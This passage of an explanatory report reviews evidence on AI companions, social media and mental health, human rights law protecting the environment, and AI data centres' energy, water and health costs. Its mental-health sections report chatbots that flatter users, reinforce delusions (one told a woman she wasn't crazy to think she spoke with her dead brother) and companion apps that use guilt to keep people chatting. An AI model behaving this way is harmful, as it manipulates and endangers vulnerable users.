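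Young people who use AI friends could be lonelier than those who don't, even if AI friends harmed nobody. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of them try an AI friend because they are lonely. Of the other 800, 29% try one out of curiosity. That makes 332 people, or 33%, with an AI friend. About 30% of them are lonely, compared with 15% of everyone else. The AI users are about twice as likely to be lonely, although their loneliness came first in every case.

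Using AI friends might also cause loneliness by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with others, or something else might cause both the loneliness and the use of AI friends. A teenager with an unhappy home, for instance, might be lonely and also want someone to talk to at night. Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026) reported that family finances, safety at home and close relationships were most strongly linked to how participants rated their lives. The researchers said they could not determine from their findings which explanation was right.

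Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show which change came first. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. So the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is somewhat better than the evidence for the reverse, and both may be true. Folk and Dunn described their analysis as exploratory.

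*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, apparently because heavier users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The key measurements of chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all came from that survey, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the app.

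### The average social media user

Most trials of social media have tested what happens when people stop using it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and the participants' wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 election, a larger team including Meta employees ran similar trials with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and over 15,000 Instagram users. Six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 seemed to account for most of the Instagram benefit.

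Noah Castelo and colleagues reported larger benefits in 2025, after asking 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Many didn't keep the block on, and those who did also lost access to games, news and work email on their phones.

These trials make it fairly credible that the average adult user suffers a small harm. They don't show how much of that harm comes from recommendation systems, because someone who deactivates Instagram also stops getting private messages, ads and other people's holiday photos.

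### Why researchers disagree about adolescents

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Other researchers, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, consider the average effect small or uncertain. In 2026, Haidt published "Seven Lines of Evidence Against Social Media". Mike Masnick replied in *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (Techdirt, 2026) that a new Pew study undermined the "panic".

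Long-term studies provide mixed evidence on whether social media use harms children's mental health. In 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues analysed data on nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later. Symptoms did not predict later use, which counts against the idea that unhappy children go online more. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester for three years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression. Both teams relied on children's own estimates of their use, which are often wrong.

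The two camps also interpret the same experiments differently. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson found no statistically reliable effect of social media on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the review mixed trials lasting a day or a week with longer ones. They argued that people who have just quit social media may feel worse for a few days, so short trials hide the benefit. The objection is reasonable, but they divided up the studies after seeing the results, which raises the risk of finding a pattern that is due to chance.

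Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether to study individuals at all. If a 14-year-old girl deletes Instagram while all her friends keep it, she may feel left out, and a trial would show little benefit even if the whole class would be happier without it. Luca Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing American colleges that received Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. This supports Haidt's argument that social media can harm a whole group, but early Facebook had no short videos and little algorithmic ranking, and its users were college students, not children.

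The evidence for a small average harm to adolescents is stronger than the evidence for no harm or for a very large one. No one has proven that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, because many other things changed in the same years.

### People who come to serious harm

A small average effect does not rule out serious harm to a minority. If one user in 20 got worse by a standard deviation and nobody else was affected, the average would change by 0.05 standard deviations, about as much as in the Facebook and Instagram trials.

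The largest published figures on people in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated the share of weekly users who showed each of several warning signs. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, which allows a rough conversion into people:

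| Warning sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the shares since October 2025. If the shares stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to a billion weekly users, the numbers in the first two rows would rise to 1.5 million and 700,000.

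These numbers are much less certain than they look, because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 560,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection software catches 90% of them, or 504,000. Suppose also that it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. That adds about 799,000 people, so more than 60% of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that its system produces false positives, but did not publish the error rates needed to correct for them. The software also misses people who never tell ChatGPT how they feel.

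The figures establish that OpenAI knows its product regularly reaches people in danger, which matters for any legal test based on what someone knew or ought to have known. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anybody's crisis. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and any product with 800 million users will have many such people among them.

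Clinical reports come closer to showing harm. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by making delusions worse. The true number could be higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if it comes up, or lower, because people with psychosis have long built delusions around whatever technology was available, such as radio and television.

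In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply to a delusion and agree with it, so chatbots have probably made some people's psychosis worse, although nobody knows how many.

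The best evidence of serious harm from social media concerns compulsive use. In a 2025 study of 4,285 American children, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues found that those who increasingly felt unable to stop using social media or became upset without it had roughly twice the risk of later suicidal behaviour. Total screen time made no clear difference to that risk. Compulsive use could still be an early symptom of distress rather than its cause.

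It is also unclear who is most at risk from chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. Yet *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users had higher wellbeing than non-users, and the link was strongest among the very lonely. Neither finding comes from a randomised trial, so both may reflect the kinds of people who choose these apps.

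### Would a different design have prevented the harm?

Design clearly affects how people respond to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they considered an early sign of dependency. They estimated that friendly versions produced one more case per 23 people than cold versions did. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and most people who show it may never be harmed. Attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions, and the typical commercial model of 2025 was about that friendly.

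Chatbots that flatter people can also make real-world social contact slightly less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to several groups for three weeks. People who discussed their problems with a chatbot that agreed with them rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot, though they did not spend less time with others. Companies have little commercial reason to remove the flattery, since 55% of another 500 people who tried three styles of chatbot preferred the flattering one. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, researchers found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt to stop people leaving a conversation, and that these tactics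 worked.

The most urgent design question is how chatbots answer people in crisis. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, each question 100 times. None directly answered the highest-risk questions, but they handled intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. The same year, Jared Moore and colleagues found that several models encouraged delusional thinking.

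Later versions seem to be better. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored an October 2025 version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with its rules, up from 77% for the August version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. Part of that second increase arose because OpenAI built the mental health test around cases that existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, so the old version was bound to get a low score. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers about severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, though they agreed only 71–77% of the time on what counted as a good answer.

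Most of these tests use short exchanges, whereas the worst cases tend to develop over weeks. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and later called recognising risk that emerges gradually a ["difficult, long-term challenge"]. The GPT-5 scores are also over a year old, so they are a poor guide to the models people use now.

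Trials of altered feeds have mostly measured emotions and political attitudes. In 2012 Facebook secretly reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, a difference of about one word in a thousand. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days, and people who saw less political hostility felt a little less angry and sad while scrolling. Neither experiment tested whether a different feed would prevent depression, either in teenagers like Ella or in anyone else.

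It is even harder to prove that a design prevents rare disasters. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a severe crisis each year and that a safer design would halve that rate. A standard trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Academic researchers could hardly ever afford this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could compare two designs on that scale if it could do so ethically and find out what happened to people afterwards.

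A family bringing a case in Strasbourg would not need a trial like that, because the "real prospect" test from *E. and Others* is much easier to meet. If chat records showed that a chatbot had repeatedly encouraged someone's delusions, and a version that challenged those delusions was already available, the family could plausibly argue causation. The same argument would be much harder to make about a feed, because no single clip is likely to have changed the outcome.

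## Can human rights law protect the biosphere?

The prevention-of-harm principle also covers the natural world, but the European Court of Human Rights hears only from people who say that a violation affected them. If a chatbot worsens someone's delusions, that person or her family can go to court, but there may be nobody with a right to complain if a wetland dries up.

Lawyers have looked for several ways around this problem. They can base claims on the harm that environmental damage does to people, argue for a separate human right to a healthy environment, or argue that nature itself should have rights.

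### The biosphere and planetary health

The biosphere is the part of the Earth where life exists, from sediments below the ocean floor to the lower atmosphere. The word usually covers all living things and the soil, water and air they live in.

"Planetary health" is a narrower idea. A commission set up by the Rockefeller Foundation and the medical journal *The Lancet* defined it in a 2015 report. The commission wanted to explain why people were living longer than ever while forests, fisheries and the climate were deteriorating. It argued that humanity had been sacrificing the health of future generations for present gains.

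The principle in Leslie and colleagues' primer refers to both planetary health and the biosphere, but neither term clearly protects a species such as a beetle that lives in a single cave. The beetle's extinction would affect planetary health only if human civilisation somehow depended on it. The beetle is part of the biosphere, but the primer refers to the biosphere's "sustainability", which would survive the beetle's loss.

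### Toxic waste near Naples

For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it toxic, around Naples and Caserta in southern Italy. The area, known in Italy as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988, and a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates in 1996, but systematic efforts to map the contamination did not begin until 2013.

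In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Italian government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the residents had not proved that the pollution caused any particular illness. The Court still found a violation of the right to life. It accepted that the risk was real and imminent because the residents had lived for years in places that the authorities themselves had identified as polluted. Scientific uncertainty was no defence, because the state's duty included investigating the danger.

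Earlier pollution cases had mostly relied on Article 8, the right to private and family life, but Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, singles out the Court's focus on the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The Court held that Italy should have identified the contaminated areas, studied the effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents what they were exposed to. The judgment became final on 30 April 2025, and Italy has two years from that date to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. Cleaning up the soil and groundwater would also benefit plants and animals, although the Court ordered these measures for the sake of the residents.

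The Court also turned some applicants away. To complain in Strasbourg, a person needs victim status, meaning the alleged violation must have affected them personally. Close relatives can sometimes qualify. In very exceptional cases, so can people who face a future violation, if they have convincing evidence that it is likely. Nobody may bring a complaint purely in the public interest (an *actio popularis*).

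The Court rejected the claims of nine applicants because they or their relatives had lived outside the 90 listed municipalities, even though some said that listed municipalities surrounded their own. It also rejected the claims of five associations, reasoning in effect that an association cannot become ill and that the members could have applied themselves.

### Why an association won and four women lost

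The European Court of Human Rights had reached the opposite outcome in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. Together with four individual women, it complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more frequent and more dangerous, especially for older women.

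The Court held that Article 8 entitles people to effective state protection from serious adverse effects of climate change on their lives, health, wellbeing and quality of life. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, partly because the country had not set a carbon budget or any other overall limit on its emissions.

Switzerland argued that its emissions were too small to make a difference. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share, whatever others do. It also applied the "real prospect" test from *E. and Others*, so nobody had to prove that the harm would have disappeared if Switzerland had acted.

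The four women nevertheless lacked victim status. In a climate case, an individual must show that she is exposed to particularly intense effects and that she has a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. Three of the women had medical records and described struggling in the heat. The Court thought public measures in Switzerland or the women's own precautions could relieve their symptoms. The fourth had asthma, but said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

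The judges set this high bar because climate change affects almost everyone, and letting anyone sue would have courts reviewing general climate policy at the request of any citizen. But if nobody could sue, even obvious government failures would escape review, so the judges compromised by letting associations sue. An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of them would individually qualify as a victim.

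The association could therefore win a case that none of the four women could bring. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* questions whether the Court's earlier case law justifies this. The result is legally awkward, since one would expect a representative to represent victims, but it makes practical sense because climate cases are expensive and the damage is spread over millions of people.

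The exception is also limited to climate change, as the Court confirmed in *Cannavacciuolo*. An association that wants to stop a factory from poisoning a river must therefore still find residents who are affected.

Winning a case does not guarantee that a government will change course. In August 2024 the Swiss government said it already met the judgment's requirements and it opposed wider standing for associations, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. Government representatives on the Committee of Ministers supervise compliance. Their next review of the Swiss case is scheduled for December 2026 and of the Italian case for March 2027, according to a Council of Europe meeting report from April 2026.

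### What a search for victims misses

No article of the European Convention protects the environment as such. In *Kyrtatos v. Greece* (2003), two property owners on the island of Tinos complained that building work had destroyed a swamp where protected birds lived. The Court was prepared to assume that the damage was severe, but it rejected that part of their case because they had not shown that the harm to the birds directly affected their own private lives.

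This approach can protect a species only indirectly, and only if its loss hurts identifiable people. If pollution were killing the fish that a village lived on, the villagers could complain about their own losses, and a court might order measures that also saved the fish.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state's legal obligations extend to people alive now. It added that the burden on later generations is a further reason for judges to review climate policy, because people not yet born cannot vote against it.

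### A separate right to a healthy environment

A right to a healthy environment would allow someone living beside a polluted river to complain about the pollution itself, without first showing that it had damaged her health or seriously disturbed her private life.

The UN Human Rights Council recognised the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in October 2021. The UN General Assembly did the same on 28 July 2022, by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights treated the General Assembly's non-binding resolution as part of the legal background and declined to decide whether the general trend towards recognising the right had created a legal obligation.

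Several regional treaties go further. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives all peoples the right to a "general satisfactory environment" favourable to their development. In 2001 the African Commission, which monitors the charter, found that Nigeria had violated this right by allowing oil companies to pollute Ogoniland. Two campaign groups had brought the complaint, and the commission welcomed it as an *actio popularis*, a type of case that the European Court of Human Rights refuses to hear.

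In the Americas, the Protocol of San Salvador (1988) includes a right to a healthy environment but does not let individuals bring complaints about it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later found the same right in the American Convention, which does allow individual complaints. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the court said that the right protects forests, rivers and seas as interests in themselves, even without evidence of a risk to individual people. In 2020, in a case brought by Indigenous communities against Argentina, it found for the first time that a state had violated the right.

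Europe has mainly guaranteed procedural rights. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 mentions everyone's right to live in an environment adequate to their health and wellbeing. It protects that right through access to information, public participation and access to courts, and gives environmental associations a privileged role.

Efforts to add the right to the European Convention have not succeeded. In 2021 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, proposed the text of an additional protocol, according to Environment People Law, a Ukrainian group. A Council of Europe study later examined several models for such a protocol, along with other options.

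In May 2025 ministers adopted a treaty on environmental crime instead. Frost (2025) reported that legal experts thought the ministers had missed a chance to protect the right itself. That September, the Committee of Ministers' *Recognition of the human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (2025) said that a working group would soon start to consider a "binding or non-binding instrument". Campaigners were still waiting in June 2026, when Human Rights Watch published *Time for Europe to Recognize the Right to a Healthy Environment* (2026).

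Governments hesitate to adopt the right to a healthy environment partly because it could obstruct projects that help the environment. Scotland's government dropped it from a planned human rights bill on 28 October 2026, saying it might create uncertainty and delay work towards net zero emissions. The Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland's *Save Our Right to A Healthy Environment* rejects this argument and says that 166 countries already protect the right in law. A neighbour could indeed invoke the right against a wind farm, but judges already balance such competing interests under Article 8.

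The right's scope depends on how lawmakers and courts define it. On the Inter-American Court's reading, it could cover the cave beetle, because the cave would matter for its own sake. If the right protected only the surroundings in which people live, nobody could invoke it for a cave that nobody visits. *Justice in the Liminal* discusses two more choices that the drafters of a European protocol would face: whether to protect future generations and whether to cover damage across borders.

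### Giving nature its own rights

The Inter-American Court went beyond its 2017 position in Advisory Opinion 32, which Chile and Colombia requested and the Court released in July 2025. By four votes to three, it endorsed recognising nature and its components as holders of rights, as a way to protect ecosystems over the long term. The Court also derived a human right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment.

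Even after the opinion, a forest cannot sue in the Inter-American Court, because only states and the Inter-American Commission can take cases there. People and organisations can petition the commission, but only about violations of human rights. For now, the opinion is most useful to national judges and legislators.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its life cycles, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce this right. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest where rare monkeys and frogs live. The judges also found violations of people's rights, including the right to water, but their findings about the forest did not depend on harm to any person.

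New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Two guardians speak for it, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. A 2022 Spanish law gave the same status to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia where pollution had caused mass fish deaths. Any person may sue on the lagoon's behalf, and the Spanish Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

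These laws offer the best protection for a species that nobody needs, but only if it lives in a place they cover. The Mar Menor law lets any Spanish resident defend a beetle in the lagoon's basin, but it does not cover beetles elsewhere in Spain.

They do not settle how much damage is too much, however. Every farm near the lagoon has some effect on it, so judges still have to weigh the lagoon's interests against those of the farmers. People also have to decide what is in a river's interests, and its guardians may disagree. Legal personality can also be short-lived. An Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons in 2017, but India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months, after the state government asked who would be liable if the rivers flooded.

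### What states owe one another

Human rights courts deal badly with the fact that greenhouse gases cross borders. On the day of its *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, said in a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025 that all states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This duty comes from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. They must act with due diligence, which means doing what can reasonably be expected of a government with their resources and knowledge. The Court called this standard "stringent" for climate change because the threat is so serious.

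Under this duty, a state may break international law if it fails to pass and enforce the rules needed to limit private emitters' emissions, even though those emissions are not automatically the state's own wrongdoing. The Court gave fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as examples of conduct that could be unlawful. It also called a clean, healthy and sustainable environment essential to the enjoyment of other human rights. Several of its judges thought it should have stated more clearly that the right to such an environment is itself binding law.

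The opinion protects the climate system as a whole, including parts that matter to no particular person. Individuals cannot use it to sue in the International Court, and one state can sue another there only if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. National judges can use it more easily. A study presented at the Council of Europe committee's meeting in March 2026 found that, although international treaties do not bind companies as directly as they bind states, national courts have indirectly recognised climate obligations for companies by interpreting national law in line with human rights treaties.

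### Are human rights the wrong tool?

One might object that human rights exist to protect human beings, and that using them to protect a swamp distorts them. The European Court partly agrees. It has said repeatedly that other treaties and national laws are better suited to protecting the environment in general. EU conservation law, for example, protects listed species whether or not people care about them. Judges who interpret human rights too broadly may also lose the cooperation of governments, as the Swiss reaction suggests.

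Defenders of the human rights approach reply that people cannot live without functioning ecosystems, so protecting people requires protecting nature. This is convincing for toxic waste and climate change, where the connection to human lives is well established, but it does not justify protecting a species that people do not depend on, such as a cave beetle.

The European Court of Human Rights already gives weight to environmental protection, though it does not grant the environment rights. When a government restricts building or logging to protect a forest, the owner may claim that it has violated their right to property. The Court has said that ownership should not take priority over environmental protection in such disputes. Human rights law therefore leaves governments considerable room to protect a species, even where it does not oblige them to.

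Supporters of rights for nature point out that a legal right does not need a human owner. The American law professor Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that if companies and ships could go to court through human representatives, trees could too. The European Court also hears complaints from companies. Legislators can therefore create rights for a lagoon, but it doesn't follow that a human rights treaty already contains them. For species of no use to people, conservation law and national laws like Spain's seem a better foundation than the right to life or to integrity.

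### What a case about an algorithmic system would have to prove

The simplest case would concern local pollution from a data centre. Suppose a new data centre in a European town runs on gas turbines, and its exhaust drifts over nearby homes. The residents would have to show that they live in the affected area, that the pollution is clearly worse than the ordinary hazards of city life, and that the authorities failed to regulate it properly. Under *Cannavacciuolo*, they might not need to prove that it had made any of them ill, although that case involved decades of pollution that the state had officially recognised.

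In such a case, the residents would not have to work out how much of the electricity went to AI, because a turbine emits the same gases whether the servers run a chatbot or store photographs.

A climate case would have to be brought by a suitable association and challenge a country's climate policy, because the Court would not examine one AI model's emissions. The association would have to show that the government had left a serious gap in that policy, for example by approving many large data centres without counting their emissions towards its national limit. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), which concerned oil exploration in the Arctic, the Court found no violation but said that states must properly assess a petroleum project's climate effects before they allow production. Campaigners could argue that the same duty applies to very large data centres. Even if they won,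 the government would have wide discretion over how to comply, so it could cut emissions from transport instead of data centres.

An algorithmic system can also damage nature through its recommendations. For example, if farms around the Mar Menor relied on a program that regularly recommended too much fertiliser, the surplus could wash into the lagoon and feed algae, which would use up the oxygen and kill the fish.

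Article 8 would require local people to show that the dying lagoon seriously affected their own lives. An enforceable right to a healthy environment would let them base their case on the state of the water. Spain's constitution mentions a right to a suitable environment, but only as a guiding principle that people can invoke in court through other legislation. A person from Madrid who had never seen the lagoon could sue on its behalf under the Mar Menor law by proving damage to the ecosystem.

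In all three versions, someone would have to connect the damage to the program. That would mean obtaining its records, comparing the doses it recommended with what the farmers spread, and estimating how much fertiliser would have reached the water without it. If the farmers had always used too much, the program may have changed nothing.

A state that relied on the International Court's opinion would have to show that another government had failed to take reasonable steps to limit emissions from its data centres. To obtain compensation, it would also have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that failure and its own losses. This would be very difficult for a whole country's data centres and practically impossible for a single AI model.

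## How much environmental damage do algorithmic systems cause?

Linking an algorithmic system to damage to a person or place means tracing a chain of causes. For example, a chatbot uses electricity to answer a question, a power station burns gas to generate that electricity, and people in a town downwind breathe the exhaust. Other chains involve the water that cools the chips and the mines that supply their metals. The evidence gets weaker further along each chain. Meters measure electricity use accurately, although companies keep most of the readings private. But nobody can directly observe that pollution from a data centre shortened someone's life.

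### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, as reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total, although the IEA gives 1.5% on another page.

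AI's share of data centres' electricity use is harder to establish because nobody meters it separately. Electricity demand from all data centres rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and Enlit World reports that demand from AI-focused ones rose by 50%. These growth rates give a rough upper limit for the AI-focused centres' share. Data centres added about 70 TWh of demand that year. If AI-focused ones accounted for all of the increase, their demand rose from 140 TWh to 210 TWh, or 43% of the total. Their share is lower if other data centres grew too. The estimate also excludes AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

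The IEA expects the AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption by 2030, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* it adds that equipment shortages make faster growth less likely in the near term. The size of the increase is uncertain. In the United States, data centres used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, according to research cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

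Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers generate their own power. In the first half of 2026, the planned capacity of US gas plants that would directly supply data centres nearly doubled, to 189 gigawatts. Developers may never build many of these plants, but nearly half of the proposed equipment is of types that pollute more per unit of electricity than an efficient modern gas plant.

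### From one prompt to a year's emissions

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Google did not say how many prompts Gemini receives, so suppose it is a billion a day. That comes to 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 87.6 million a year. If the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for a country that still burns a lot of gas and some coal, the prompts cause about 35,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

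| Assumption | Electricity per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 88 GWh | 35,000 tonnes |
| Count only the AI chips while they are working (0.10 Wh) | 37 GWh | 15,000 tonnes |
| Use Google's own emissions figure (0.03 g per prompt) | 88 GWh | 11,000 tonnes |
| One prompt in 100 starts a long task that uses 100 Wh | 452 GWh | 181,000 tonnes |

Google's emissions figure is low mainly because the company takes credit for the clean electricity it buys, some of which enters the grid far from the data centre. The last row matters most because a median describes only the prompt in the middle. It hardly changes if a few users set an AI agent to work for hours, even though those few tasks can use more electricity than all the ordinary questions put together. The 100 watt-hours figure is hypothetical, and Google has not published an average that could replace it.

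The number of prompts matters just as much, since doubling it doubles the total impact, and so does the model. The French developer Mistral estimated in 2025 that a one-page answer from its Large 2 model produces 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent. At the same billion prompts a day, that would be 416,000 tonnes a year. The two companies measured different models, different lengths of answer and different parts of the supply chain, so the gap doesn't show that Mistral is 38 times as wasteful.

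Google's data centres used about 30.8 TWh in 2024, roughly 350 times the starting case, so ordinary text questions are unlikely to account for much of the industry's growth. The energy figure for a single prompt also goes out of date quickly because, according to Enlit World, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption has still risen because people use AI more and for more energy-intensive tasks.

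### Water, metals and waste

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres this way in 2023. The power stations that supplied them consumed around 800 billion litres, twelve times as much. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt includes only the water used for cooling in data centres, while Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres per page also includes water used further up the supply chain.

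A national total for water use is a poor measure of damage, because taking a litre may harm nobody in a wet region but leave a farmer or a river short during a drought. Operators can switch to cooling systems that evaporate less water, but these usually need more electricity, which adds to air pollution around power stations.

Hardware is the least documented source of environmental damage from algorithmic systems. Making chips takes large amounts of electricity and very pure water, and servers contain mined metals such as copper, gold and tantalum. These metals pass through so many traders and smelters that it is seldom possible to link a particular server to a polluted river near a particular mine. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of discarded equipment in total from 2020 to 2030. The world throws away over 60 million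 tonnes of electronics every year, so AI's share would be small, but old servers can still poison the people who take them apart by hand.

### Illness and early death

Coal and gas power stations release nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and coal stations also release sulphur dioxide. These pollutants contribute to asthma attacks, heart disease and early death. In *Health-Informed Computing* (first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*), Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of this harm comes from American data centres.

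The researchers divided the country into 14 grid regions, calculated the data centres' share of each region's electricity use, and attributed the same share of the region's power-station pollution to them. They then added the exhaust from backup diesel generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow. They used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to estimate where the pollution would travel and how many extra illnesses and deaths it would cause.

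| Year | Early deaths (range) | Health cost in billions of dollars (range) | Share of the health cost of all stationary fuel burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 (320–546) | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) | 1.3% |
| 2028, low growth | 705 (529–880) | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) | 2.0% |
| 2028, high growth | 1,262 (947–1,576) | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) | 3.5% |

The model estimates these deaths by adding up very small increases in risk across millions of people, so no one could name the individuals who died. Its ranges reflect disagreement about how deadly the pollution is, not errors in the estimate of how much there was.

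There are also good reasons to doubt that estimate. COBRA's projections of other emissions are based on the regulations in force in May 2018. Companies that buy wind and solar power can object that Han and colleagues gave them no credit for it, although a wind farm in Texas does not reduce pollution near a coal plant in West Virginia. Han and colleagues also assigned pollution to data centres in proportion to their electricity use, which does not show which power stations would have run less without them. If those were mostly coal and gas plants, the true toll is higher than estimated. Han and colleagues call their results a "first-order approximation" and say that the national effects are modest.

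In the worst-affected county, however, the cost per household was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants help power data centres in neighbouring Virginia, so the people harmed may live far from any data centre.

Han and colleagues also simulated moving one technology company's computing among its 13 American sites. Sending work to the sites with the lowest carbon emissions cut emissions by 7% but raised the health cost by nearly 3%. When they chose sites to reduce the health cost instead, it fell by 26%, and emissions and electricity bills also fell slightly.

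### The turbines at Southaven

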